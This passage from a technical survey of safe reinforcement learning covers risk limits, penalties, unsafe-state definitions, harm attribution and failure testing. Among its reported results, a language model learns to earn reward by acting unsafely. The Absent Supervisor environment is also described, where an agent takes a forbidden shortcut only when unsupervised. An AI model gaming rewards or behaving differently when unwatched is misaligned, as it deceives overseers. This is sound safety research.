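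*Safety Modulation* (2025) replaces the reward for an action with a strongly negative one only if the expected total cost after that action exceeds a set limit. The designer chooses this limit instead of the exact size of a penalty, but the agent has to learn to estimate the cost from experience. If its estimate for a dangerous action is too low, the agent receives the full reward for taking it.

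### Whether a reward can express a risk limit

With a risk limit of 0.05, the delivery robot's best policy takes the ramp and the detour equally often. Suppose it takes the ramp with probability θ and the detour otherwise. With a penalty of C, its expected return is

6 + θ(3 − 0.1C)

If C is below 30, the return is highest at θ = 1 (always taking the ramp), which has a risk of 0.1. If C is above 30, it is highest at θ = 0, which has no risk but gives up the extra return that the limit allows. At exactly 30, every θ gives the same return, so no penalty makes θ = 0.5, which has a risk of 0.05, the only optimum.

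No reward, however complicated, can make a coin toss between two policies the only best policy. The coin toss's expected return is the average of the two policies' expected returns, so it can't be higher than both.

Massiani and colleagues give a similar example, in which a penalty of 10 makes all policies equally good, from those that never fail to those that always fail. They explain that this is consistent with strong duality, a well-known theorem which says that a suitable penalty exists for every problem of this kind. The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy of the penalised problem also solves the constrained problem, but a learning algorithm may find a different optimal policy.

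Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the estimated risk is above the limit and lowering it while the risk is below. The delivery robot's penalty would hover around 30. If the robot's policy allowed only one action per state, training would keep switching the policy between the ramp and the detour. The robot might take each route about half the time over training, but the policy the designer saves at the end would have a risk of either 0.1 or 0.

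The designer could get the mixture by making the coin toss part of the environment. Suppose the robot sees the result before each delivery, and the designer adds a large penalty for using the ramp after tails. With C = 10, the best policy is then to take the ramp after heads and the detour after tails, which has a risk of 0.05. But the designer had to know the right proportion beforehand, so the reward specifies the solution instead of the risk limit.

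A Markov reward depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. It also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a task can be expressed this way and, if so, construct a suitable reward. The algorithms apply when the environment is finite and the designer knows it exactly.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses constrained MDPs and goals that involve risk as challenges to the idea that a single reward can capture every goal. If every optimal policy for a goal has to remember the past, no Markov reward leads to the same behaviour, because a policy that uses only the current state can always maximise expected return. Adding a record of past violations to the state solves this problem for a risk limit, but it doesn't help with the delivery robot's mixture, which needs no memory.

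### Where penalties are enough

These difficulties concern limits that allow some risk. If violations must never happen, and the agent can meet that requirement, Massiani and colleagues show that the problem becomes an ordinary MDP restricted to the states from which the agent can avoid failure. The best policy then needs no randomness, and a large enough penalty keeps the agent in those states. The delivery robot illustrates this, even though the ramp is random. With any penalty above 30, it takes the detour every time, as it would if the designer had forbidden all risk.

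This reply holds only if a policy with no risk exists. If even the safest policy can fail, Massiani and colleagues recommend considering a limit on the risk instead of penalties, which they expect to lead to worse policies.

A safety requirement can depend on what the agent has already done, as well as on its current state. In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) add an automaton's state to the environment's state and apply a penalty when the automaton detects a violation. In their Minecraft-like example, touching lava is unsafe until the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it could build a bridge. A designer could similarly penalise the hospital robot only for entering the ward before disinfecting.

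The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it replaces later rewards. In the formula that Omi and colleagues use, the penalty replaces the task reward at every step after the violation, because the automaton can't leave its violated state. If the episode continued after a hospital robot forgot to disinfect, the robot would receive the same reward whatever it did, so it would have no incentive to finish its delivery or leave the ward. A one-time penalty that left the later rewards in place would give it an incentive to finish the delivery.

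## What a set of unsafe states leaves out

Risk limits and penalties need a definition of a violation, usually a set of unsafe states. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that such a set cannot define safety in general, because a safe policy and an unsafe one may visit the same states. In practice, engineers can also overlook a hazard or forbid too much, and a list of states doesn't record how bad a violation was or who caused it.

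### Safe policies instead of safe states

Moldovan and Abbeel study agents that explore an environment they do not fully know. Their first counterexample has a home state S, two other states B and F, and a sink E that the agent can never leave.

| State | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S | a | B with probability 0.8, E with probability 0.2 |
| B | a | F |
| B | b | S |
| B | c | B with probability 0.9, E with probability 0.1 |
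| F | b | B |

One policy takes action a in S and, if it reaches B, moves back and forth between B and F for ever. It risks the sink only once, so at any later time the agent can still get home with probability 0.8. Another policy takes a in S and then c at every step. After taking c ten times, the agent has avoided the sink with probability 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.28, and this probability keeps falling towards zero.

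Both policies take action a in S, and both visit B. Forbidding either that action in S or visits to B would rule out the safe policy, while allowing both would leave the unsafe policy possible. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety should be defined for policies instead of for states or state-action pairs.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the designer could forbid action c in B, which rules out the unsafe policy and leaves the safe one. But safety does also depend on the number of visits, as the example is meant to show. Suppose a 0.7 chance of getting home is enough. The agent can then use c once, which leaves a chance of 0.72, but not twice, which leaves 0.648. Forbidding c is therefore stricter than necessary, but allowing it would let the agent use it twice. The same problem arises with action a in S if the required chance is 0.8, because an agent that makes two trips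 has only a 0.64 chance of surviving both.

Moldovan and Abbeel instead call a policy δ-safe if an agent that is recalled at some time T can return to its home state with probability at least δ. For example, a helicopter with a δ-safe policy can land safely with probability δ when the experiment ends. Formally, there must be a return policy for which

E[P(the agent gets home from s_T)] ≥ δ

where the expectation covers the recall time, the agent's movements up to then and its uncertainty about the environment. Here δ is a minimum chance of success, so δ = 0.95 corresponds to a risk limit of 0.05.

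The formula averages over recall times, so it is weaker than a guarantee for every moment. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, the policy that always uses c scores about 0.08 and fails. With γ = 0.5, the recall comes after one step on average, and the same policy scores 0.86. It would count as safe at a level of 0.8, although it is certain to end in the sink if no recall comes.

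### The difficulty of checking for a way home

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this using 3SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "x or y or not z".

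The proof turns the clauses of a 3SAT problem into a maze. For each clause, the way home passes through one of three states, and the agent can leave a state only if the corresponding part of the clause is true. The agent does not know the variables' values and considers every combination equally likely. It therefore has some chance of getting home exactly when all the clauses can be true together, so a method that could always determine whether the agent has such a chance could also solve 3SAT.

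The difficulty comes from the agent's uncertainty about the environment. Another of Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexamples shows that removing this uncertainty by planning with the average of all the possible environments can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody has locked the only door home for good. The robot's chance of getting home is 50 percent, however often it tries the door. In the average environment, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, so ten attempts would give a 99.9 percent chance of getting home.

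Moldovan and Abbeel also use the average, but subtract a correction that is larger for moves whose results are more uncertain. This gives a lower bound on the chance of getting home, so any policy whose bound meets the required level is safe by the original definition. The computer first finds the best way home from every state, then the best exploration policy that passes this test. The test is too cautious. In one grid world, a move that was safe with probability 0.8 passed only if the required level was 0.6 or lower.

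They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them. An explorer with no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater. The rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain at a safety level of 0.98, and about eleven times as much at 0.70, measured by how much its uncertainty fell. Planning with the plain average at a level of 0.98 worked as badly as having no constraint.

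### Adding the remaining risk allowance to the state

In an earlier example, a hospital robot had to disinfect before entering the ward, and the simple solution was to add the missing part of the history to the state. The same approach might work here if the state records how much risk the agent may still take.

*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) develops this idea for several measures of risk. At each step, the agent chooses an action and an allowance for each state that may follow. If the measure is an expected cost, the cost of the step plus the average of the new allowances must not exceed the current allowance.

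In the counterexample, a required level of 0.8 means an allowance of 0.2 at home. An agent in the sink has already failed, so the sink needs an allowance of 1. If r is the allowance in B, action a in S requires

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × r ≤ 0.2

so r has to be 0. The agent may then move between B and F, but may not use c. If it goes home, it arrives with an allowance of 0 and can't set out again. With a required level of 0.7, it would start with 0.3 and reach B with 0.125. It could use c once, after which its allowance would be about 0.03, too little for a second use.

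A set of forbidden pairs can therefore define safety if each pair consists of a state and an allowance. A pair is forbidden when the allowance is smaller than the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from that state. I think the first counterexample shows only that the original states contained too little information, which doesn't rule out defining safety with some other set of states.

The new set has a different meaning, however. The sink with an allowance of 1 is a permitted pair, because the plan accounted for that outcome. The allowance shows whether the agent is keeping to its risk limit, not whether anything has gone wrong. The allowance can also depend on a coin toss. Under a risk limit of 0.05, the delivery robot's best policy takes the ramp after heads, with an allowance of 0.1, and the detour after tails, with an allowance of 0, for an average of 0.05.

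Calculating the allowances also requires known transition probabilities, which Moldovan and Abbeel's agents don't have. The agents' states would have to include everything the agent believes about the environment as well. This is possible in theory, but Moldovan and Abbeel's hardness result still applies.

The calculation is simpler if the limit applies to costs the agent has actually incurred. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining cost budget z to the state. It starts at the full budget d, and after a step with cost l it becomes

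(z − l) / γ

where γ is the discount factor for costs. With d = 1, γ = 0.9 and a cost of 0.1 at every step, z stays at 1 for ever, because the discounted costs never add up to more than 1. If z falls below 0, the agent pays a large fixed penalty at each step instead of its ordinary task cost. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best policy in this new problem needs only the current state and z. Training with randomly chosen starting budgets can also produce one policy for a whole range of budgets. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a similar budget for damage and argues that it contains all the information about the past that an optimal policy needs.

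Both papers require the agent to stay within its budget with certainty. In the counterexample, the agent could then never leave home, because its first step can lead to the sink. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) considers this requirement a fundamental limitation of Sauté RL and warns that it can cause problems for the learning algorithm. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) keeps the budget in the state but also considers a limit on the average cost, which permits some risk.

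### Missing and unobserved variables

The state in the counterexample leaves out the risk already taken, but a state can also leave out a fact about the present. Suppose the delivery robot's ramp is wet on one day in ten, and the robot always slips on a wet ramp and never on a dry one. If the state doesn't include whether the ramp is wet, the designer sees only a ramp with a crash probability of 0.1. If the state did include it, the robot could take the ramp on dry days and the detour on wet ones, for an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 with no risk. Without this information, the robot can avoid all risk only by always taking the detour, for a return of 6.

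A missing variable can also make it impossible to label a state correctly. If a hospital room is dangerous only while an X-ray machine is on, and the state contains only the robot's position, the designer has to forbid the room all the time or not at all.

Even if the designer's model includes the variable, the agent may have no sensor for it. The labels are then correct, but the agent can't use them. In Moldovan and Abbeel's second counterexample, an agent can leave home for a state from which the way back leads through either U or L, and it considers the two equally likely. Someone who knew the environment could always find a way home. The agent has to guess, and if a wrong guess is final, its chance of getting home is 0.5. Therefore, when the agent can't observe everything, a state is safe only if the agent can find a safe way out with the information it has.

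### Hazards that nobody listed

A designer can include a variable or forbid a state only after thinking of the danger. Bragg and Habli (2018) argue in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that engineers can't foresee every way a complex learning system may fail. Constraints chosen during design therefore can't guarantee that the system will stay safe throughout its use.

This is one reason researchers have looked for general rules to replace part of the list, such as avoiding side effects or avoiding changes that can't be undone. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses an example from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. An agent has to reach a goal, but a box blocks the direct path. The agent earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 per step. If it pushes the box straight down, it reaches the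 goal in five steps and earns 45 points, but the box ends up in a corner and the agent can't get it out. If it pushes the box sideways, it takes seven steps and earns 43. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, deducts 10 points if the box ends up in the corner.

A designer listing unsafe states might not think to include a box stuck in a corner, but a rule against irreversible changes would cover it. Moldovan and Abbeel apply such a rule to the agent's own movements by requiring that it be able to return to where it started. This would keep a rover out of a crater it couldn't leave, even if no engineer had marked the crater on a map.

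But whether a change counts as reversible depends on what the state contains. The Mars rover's states are squares of terrain, so a rover that crushed an instrument and then drove home would count as having returned. If the state contained every detail of the world, including the clock and the battery, the agent could never return to an earlier state. The designer still has to decide which changes matter, although this may be easier than listing every hazard.

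Irreversibility also differs from harm. The delivery robot is forbidden to enter the restricted room, even though it can drive in and out without leaving a trace. Some irreversible actions are also good, as Ray and colleagues objected. The general rule can therefore add to the list of requirements but can't replace it.

### Sets that are too wide

A cautious designer might respond to unknown hazards by forbidding everything that could be dangerous. If the detour were also forbidden, perhaps because it passes an office where somebody might open a door, the delivery robot could only wait, as with the overcautious filter.

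The Mars test had a similar problem. At a safety level of 1.0, the rover could not explore at all. Bragg and Habli add that excessive constraints might make a system less safe, because they could prevent the agent from taking the safe action.

Suppose a self-driving car must not hit anyone and must not cross a solid line. A child runs into the road, and the car can avoid her only by crossing the line. Whatever the car does now leads to a forbidden state. If all forbidden states count equally, the specification treats crossing the line as no better than hitting the child.

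### Severity

The probability of a violation has the same weakness. By this measure, the delivery robot's restricted room is ten times as bad as the ramp. But if entering the room has a cost of 1 and a crash has a cost of 100, the ramp's expected cost is ten times the room's.

Costs solve this problem only if people can agree on them. Somebody has to decide how many visits to the restricted room are as bad as one crash, and the answer may depend on whether the room contains cleaning supplies or medical records. A designer who can't choose a number may still be able to rank the violations. The car could first find the actions with the lowest probability of hitting someone, and then choose one that avoids crossing the solid line if it can. But under a strict ranking, the car would cross any number of solid lines to reduce the probability of a collision by one in a billion.

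### Who caused the harm

A severity score still doesn't show whether the agent was responsible. If another driver hits the agent's car while it is stopped at a red light, the episode contains a collision. The car's state may be identical to that of a car that was hit after stopping suddenly on a motorway for no reason.

Counterfactual definitions of harm compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They can disagree about the same event because they use different alternatives. Suppose a shelf is about to fall on a person next to the delivery robot. If the robot waits, the shelf causes an injury of severity 10. If it pushes the person aside, it causes a bruise of severity 2. If it sounds its horn, the person steps away unhurt.

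| Action | Severity of the injury | Label if any injury is unsafe | Harm compared with waiting | Harm compared with the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 10 | unsafe | 0 | 10 |
| push | 2 | unsafe | none, and it prevents 8 | 2 |
| horn | 0 | safe | none, and it prevents 10 | 0 |

Waiting and pushing get the same label, even though pushing left the person better off than waiting would have. Both caused harm compared with the best action, but waiting caused five times as much as pushing.

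Comparing the robot's action with inaction is suitable if the robot only has to avoid making things worse. But under this comparison, a robot that stands by while the shelf falls isn't held responsible, and it isn't always clear what inaction means. For example, a car at motorway speed keeps moving when nobody touches the controls, so doing nothing isn't safe. If the robot has a duty to protect people, comparing its action with the best one available is suitable. This makes the robot responsible for every accident it could have prevented, which is a demanding standard for a parcel-delivery robot.

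Both comparisons can fail when there are several possible causes. Suppose a robot knocks someone over, and a second robot would have done the same a moment later. The person would have fallen anyway, so comparing the first robot's action with waiting shows no harm, but most people would say the first robot caused the fall.

An MDP also doesn't contain enough information to settle every such question. Suppose that driving fast and driving slowly each injure somebody with probability 0.5, and a robot that drove fast has injured someone. If it had driven slowly, it might have injured the same person, or it might have injured nobody because driving slowly causes injuries only when driving fast wouldn't. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. An engineer needs a causal model of how the same circumstances would have affected each action to tell them apart. This distinction matters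 when people want to assign responsibility for a particular injury, but not for many limits on risk, which concern only how often injuries happen.

### Exploring with an unknown safety limit

Some of these gaps exist because people can't write down the whole set in advance, so researchers have tried to learn it from data. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) let an agent find the unsafe states without entering them. Each state has a safety value, such as how gentle a slope is, and is unsafe if that value is below a known threshold. The agent doesn't know the values at first but can measure them, with some noise, in the states it visits.

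This would be impossible if neighbouring states could have completely unrelated values. Turchetta and colleagues therefore assume that the value can change by at most L per unit of distance. If the agent is confident that a state has a value of at least l, every state at distance d is safe as long as

l − L · d ≥ threshold

For example, with l = 5, L = 1 per metre and a threshold of 2, every state within 3 metres is safe. The agent must also know at least one safe state to start from, and where each action leads.

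A state with a safe value may still leave the agent no safe way out, so the agent enters a state only if it can get there and back through safe states. Among the states it may visit that could help it prove further states safe, it measures the one whose value is most uncertain. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy.

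They tested this on a simulated rover in a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill and a crater. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a cautious limit of 25 degrees. It explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck, and one without the slope limit attempted an unsafe climb. The agent needs both checks. This supports Moldovan and Abbeel's concern about being able to return, but it also keeps the idea of unsafe states.

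In the test, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower safety margins than the theorem requires, because the required margins would have made the rover very cautious. They set the lower bound about 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate. If their statistical model is right, the true value of any one state is below this bound about 8 percent of the time. The absence of failures is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it with margins this narrow.

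The method also learns only where to find a kind of danger that someone has already identified. Here that danger was steep slopes, and a rover that measures only slopes won't learn to avoid soft sand.

### Learning from demonstrations

In apprenticeship learning, an expert demonstrates a task, and the agent infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. The agent then learns a policy for that reward. If the expert avoids dangerous states, the agent might learn to avoid them too.

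*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) describes an agent that crosses an 8 by 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some cells are unsafe, and at each step the agent has a 20 percent chance of moving at random. The agent learned from 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The learned policy still had an 82.6 percent probability of reaching an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

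The demonstrations taught the agent where the goal was, but gave it no reason to treat the unsafe cells differently from other low-reward cells. An expert who always goes around a place might be avoiding a danger or might just not need to go there.

The expert's policy had a 24.6 percent probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. At that rate, thousands of the 10,000 demonstrated episodes should have been unsafe. All of them were safe, so the demonstrations must have left out the failures. Zhou and Li point out that people tend to demonstrate only successes, especially when a failure could destroy a vehicle. The learned policy was more than three times as likely to fail as the expert's.

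To correct this, Zhou and Li add a formal limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe cell. A program called a model checker calculates this probability for each policy. If the probability is above the limit, the program produces a counterexample, a set of unsafe trajectories whose combined probability exceeds the limit. The agent then looks for a reward that favours the expert's behaviour over these trajectories. The new policy's failure probability was 19.0 percent with a limit of 20 percent, and 4.2 percent with a limit of 5 percent.

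This worked well, but only because somebody specified the unsafe cells for the model checker; the demonstrations didn't supply that information. Zhou and Li also acknowledge that there may be no policy that both meets the limit and stays close to the expert's behaviour, which is likely when the expert takes more risk than the limit allows. In that case, they give up some similarity to the expert.

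### Learning written rules from warnings

Low and Kumar argued that people often find it easier to recognise danger than to write a rule against it. In an April 2026 study, Gallego tests whether a language model can infer the rule from warnings alone. The model plans a sequence of actions, and a simulator carries it out and marks each dangerous step with a single bit, which doesn't show why the step was dangerous or how serious the danger was. After a few episodes, the model reads the results and, with its parameters unchanged, rewrites a short list of rules in ordinary English, which it follows in the next round.

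The study used five environments based on AI Safety Gridworlds, with three rounds of three episodes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the last round was zero in all five environments. In the box environment, the model wrote that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe. This rule is about a transition, so a list of forbidden cells could not express it. People can also read and correct such rules.

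Without the warnings, the model learned to earn reward by acting unsafely. In a boat race where it was supposed to go clockwise, its hidden score fell from 20, the best possible, to −10 after two rounds of reflecting on reward alone.

Gallego also added false alarms on some harmless steps. Even when half of the harmless steps produced warnings, the average hidden score was 85 percent of the score without false alarms. The model could compare several episodes and ignore warnings that didn't fit a pattern.

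I think this average makes the method look more robust than it was. In the box environment, the score fell from 43 to 35, or to 81 percent of its original value, but an agent that pushes the box into the corner every time also scores 35. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a forbidden shortcut that reduces visible reward only if a supervisor is present. The score there fell from 41 to 17, or to 41 percent of its original value, and 17 is the score for taking the shortcut every time. So the false alarms removed all the benefit of the warnings in two of the five environments. Part of the drop in Absent Supervisor may be due to chance, because the starting score of 41 was well above the median of 25 without false alarms in the main results.

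The result was even stranger in the boat race, where the score became negative with false alarms on 5 percent of harmless steps but recovered at higher rates. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms mislead the model, while many lead it to treat the warnings as unreliable. With so few runs, the result could also be due to chance.

The study did not test missed warnings, which Gallego expects to be worse than false alarms. The model can discount warnings that appear without a pattern, but it has no evidence of a danger that never triggers a warning. For the same reason, the written rules cover only the kinds of failure the agent has already experienced, so an agent that never pushes a box cannot learn that pushing one can be dangerous.

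## Testing and monitoring for unsafe episodes

Once people decide which episodes count as unsafe, they can check whether a trained agent produces any. They can test the agent before using it, or monitor it while it runs and try to step in before a violation occurs.

The simplest test is to run the agent from many random starting states and use the share of unsafe episodes to estimate the policy's risk. But if the risk is 0.001, a tester needs 1,000 episodes on average to see one unsafe episode. At 30 seconds per simulated episode, that takes more than eight hours. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to choose tests that the agent is more likely to fail.

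### Searching with a genetic algorithm

Zolfagharian and colleagues (2022) present STARLA, a search method that uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with a set of episodes, changes and combines the best ones, and repeats this over several generations. STARLA favours an episode if its return is low, if a classifier gives it a high probability of being unsafe, or if the agent was unsure of its actions. For example, an agent that prefers left to right by only 0.52 to 0.48 might switch after a small disturbance.

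STARLA creates new episodes in two ways. Mutation changes one state slightly, for instance by shifting the cart in Cart-Pole, and runs the agent from there. Crossover cuts two episodes at states that look alike to the agent and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. Crossover saves time because it needs no simulation, but the resulting episode may be impossible. The researchers therefore run the final candidates in the simulator and keep only those that the agent can carry out and that contain a violation.

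Two states look alike to the agent if its Q-values for them fall into the same intervals. For intervals of width d, the condition is

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suppose d = 1 and the agent values left at 52.3 and right at 53.8. Rounding up gives (53, 54). A state with values of 52.9 and 53.1 also gives (53, 54), so both belong to the same *abstract state*. A state with values of 52.9 and 54.2 gives (53, 55) and belongs to a different one.

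The classifier is a random forest, which averages the answers of decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the data. Its input records which abstract states occur in an episode, but not their order. For Cart-Pole, the researchers trained and tested it on 2,111 episodes, of which 733 were unsafe.

The width d has a large effect on accuracy. With d = 0.005, there were 195,073 abstract states, and the forest classified 63 percent of episodes correctly, about the same as if it had labeled every episode safe. With so many states, few occurred in more than one episode, so there was little to learn from. With d = 1, there were 1,035 abstract states and the accuracy was 97 percent. With d = 100, there were only four, and the accuracy fell to 77 percent because safe and dangerous situations had merged.

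The researchers compared STARLA with random testing on the same number of simulated episodes. STARLA starts from 1,500 random episodes, which a tester may already have from earlier work, so they compared the two both with and without counting these.

| Environment | Are the first 1,500 episodes counted? | Episodes run | Unsafe, random testing | Unsafe, STARLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | no | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 | 32% |
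| Cart-Pole | yes | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 | 25% |
| Mountain-Car | no | 2,948 | 390 | 466 | 19% |
| Mountain-Car | yes | 4,448 | 591 | 657 | 11% |

The gains are statistically significant but modest. The Cart-Pole agent left the track in about a third of its random episodes, so a tester hardly needed a sophisticated search to find a violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect real agents to fail much less often, and note that random testing could still find more failures where simulations are fast and take little compute.

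In the smaller Cart-Pole comparison, 44 percent of STARLA's episodes were unsafe. STARLA searches for unsafe episodes, so this figure is not an estimate of the agent's risk. Random testing estimates the risk at 33 percent, but only for the range of starting states that the testers chose.

Some of the unsafe episodes STARLA finds may occur only if a sensor is faulty. In the final check, the agent sometimes chose a different action from the one in the candidate episode. The researchers then showed it the candidate's state instead of its actual state, and discarded the episode only if the agent still chose differently. They consider this acceptable because real sensors are imperfect and the two states were usually similar. In Cart-Pole, 94 percent of these pairs had a cosine distance below 0.25. But cosine distance ignores the overall size of the values. If one state has double the position,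 speed, angle and angular speed of another, the distance between them is 0, even if one cart is 1.3 units from the centre and the other is 2.6 units away and has left the track.

The researchers also used the unsafe episodes to learn when the agent fails. They trained decision trees to separate unsafe episodes from safe ones. In Cart-Pole, the trees' median precision and recall were both about 99 percent. However, the unsafe episodes came from the search and the safe ones from random runs, so the trees may partly have learned to recognise how an episode was generated.

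One of the resulting rules describes a cart near the right edge of the track with its pole leaning far to the right. The researchers write that the agent then has to push the cart right, over the edge. But their criteria don't count a fallen pole as a violation, so the agent may be able to end the episode safely by letting the pole fall before the cart leaves the track. It has learned not to do this because it earns a reward for every step that the pole stays up.

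### Testing agents that seldom fail

A good search for failures saves more time when failures are rare. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested four agents that had failed only 56 to 226 times in 100,000 random tests. They argue that the reward is a poor guide for finding these agents' failures. In their version of Cart-Pole, every successful episode earns exactly 500, so the reward doesn't show which episodes nearly failed.

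In Prior Random Testing (PRT), the tester uses knowledge of the task to specify which starting conditions look hardest. In Cart-Pole, these are a cart far from the centre and a pole that is already tilted, both moving as fast as the test range allows. PRT gives priority to these conditions and places each new test in a large gap between earlier ones. Suppose the starting condition is a single number from 0 to 1, and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test is at or close to 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, and the one after that is near 0.5. Spreading the tests out matters because an agent can succeed in a hard case and still fail in an easier one.

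The table shows the average number of tests each method needed to find a first failure. MDPFuzz is an earlier method that uses rewards to guide its search.

| Environment | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | MDPFuzz | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 226 | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain-Car | 56 | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

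In Cart-Pole, MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing to find a failure. In Mountain-Car, where the return measures how long the car took to reach the goal, MDPFuzz needed the fewest tests, 96 on average. But that average can't include the 2,000 passing tests it received in advance. A tester who had to run those first would find a failure sooner with PRT.

Lin and colleagues count a test as valid only if some sequence of actions can pass it. This excludes irrecoverable starting states. If a test began with the delivery robot in the slide, the robot would crash under any policy, so the crash would show nothing about the policy being tested. The researchers checked that the hardest starting conditions in each environment could be solved.

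Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, reduce the number of simulator runs with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how an episode will unfold. They train it on the log of the agent's own training, so it needs no new runs. Given only the starting conditions, the world model generates several imagined episodes, including the actions the agent would probably take. At each imagined step t, it estimates the probability dₜ that the episode ends there and the probability yₜ that this ending would be a failure. The score of an imagined episode is

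d₁y₁ + (1 − d₁)d₂y₂ + (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)d₃y₃ + …

For example, if d is 0.2, 0.5 and 1 over three steps, and y is 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.30. The method averages this score over the imagined episodes, and the tester runs only promising starting conditions in the real simulator.

Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 simulator runs in each of three environments. In Parking, where a car has to reach a parking space, the best version of their method found 14.5 new failures on average, compared with 11.2 for the best competing method. In Humanoid, where a robot has to stay upright, the averages were 21.5 and 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance. In DonkeyCar, where a car has to follow a road using camera images, they were 12.2 and 6.8. The version that did best in Humanoid and DonkeyCar found only 6.6 failures in Parking, so a tester with a new agent wouldn't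 know in advance which version to use.

The study also shows that failure counts can easily mislead. A training log records whether the agent failed at the time, but the agent kept learning afterwards. When Xu and colleagues reran the finished agent from the same starting conditions, 2 percent of the labels changed in Parking, 8 percent in Humanoid and 10 percent in DonkeyCar. With the new labels, the failure rate in Parking fell from 2.6 to 1.4 percent. Some searches also start from known failures and find them again. One version of the method produced about 37 failures in 50 DonkeyCar runs, but 33 of these were exact repeats from the log. Xu and colleagues therefore count only new failures.

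Their definition of failure still mixes safety with performance. A Parking episode fails if the car collides or doesn't park, so stopping harmlessly next to the space counts as a failure just as hitting another vehicle does.

He et al. test for safety faults and reward faults in two separate stages. In the first, they look for safety failures and record everything the agent does. In the second, they train another agent on these recordings, without further simulation, and start it from the same states as the original agent. If the new agent earns more reward, they report an "optimality bug". This comparison is useful when the best possible return is unknown, because there is then no obvious threshold for a reward fault. The method found an average of about 2,500 optimality bugs per environment.

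But a challenger can also earn more by taking risks. The delivery robot earns a return of 6 by taking the detour, while a challenger that drives through the restricted room earns 9.5. The test would then report the robot's safe behaviour as a bug. To avoid this, the tester has to discard every comparison in which the challenger breaks a safety requirement.

### What a clean test shows

Sometimes a test finds no violations at all. If an agent's risk is ρ and the n test episodes are independent, the probability that none of them is unsafe is

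(1 − ρ)ⁿ

The higher the risk, the less likely a clean result becomes. At some value of ρ, this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − ρ)ⁿ = 0.05, so ρ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test episodes and none is unsafe, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95 percent upper bound on its risk of an unsafe episode. An agent with a higher risk would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing all n episodes safely. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

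A delivery robot that always takes the ramp has a 35 percent chance of completing ten deliveries without a crash, so ten clean deliveries are weak evidence that it is safe. To support a risk limit of 0.05, the robot needs 59 clean deliveries. For a limit of one in a million, it needs about three million.

*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) presents a tool that uses this kind of calculation to test programs that behave randomly, including reinforcement learning software. The tester chooses the highest acceptable probability of a violation and how certain the test should be to expose a program that exceeds it. For a 1 percent probability and 98 percent certainty, the tool runs the program 390 times, because 0.99³⁹⁰ is just under 0.02. For 0.1 percent and 99.9 percent, it needs just under 7,000 runs.

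Christensen and colleagues also state that if all the runs pass, the requirement holds with a probability of 98 percent. The calculation doesn't support this, because it gives the chance that a bad agent fails the test. The chance that an agent which passed is good also depends on how common good agents are. Suppose one agent in 100 has no risk and the other 99 each have a risk of just over 1 percent per run. After 390 clean runs, the probability that an agent is safe is only about a third.

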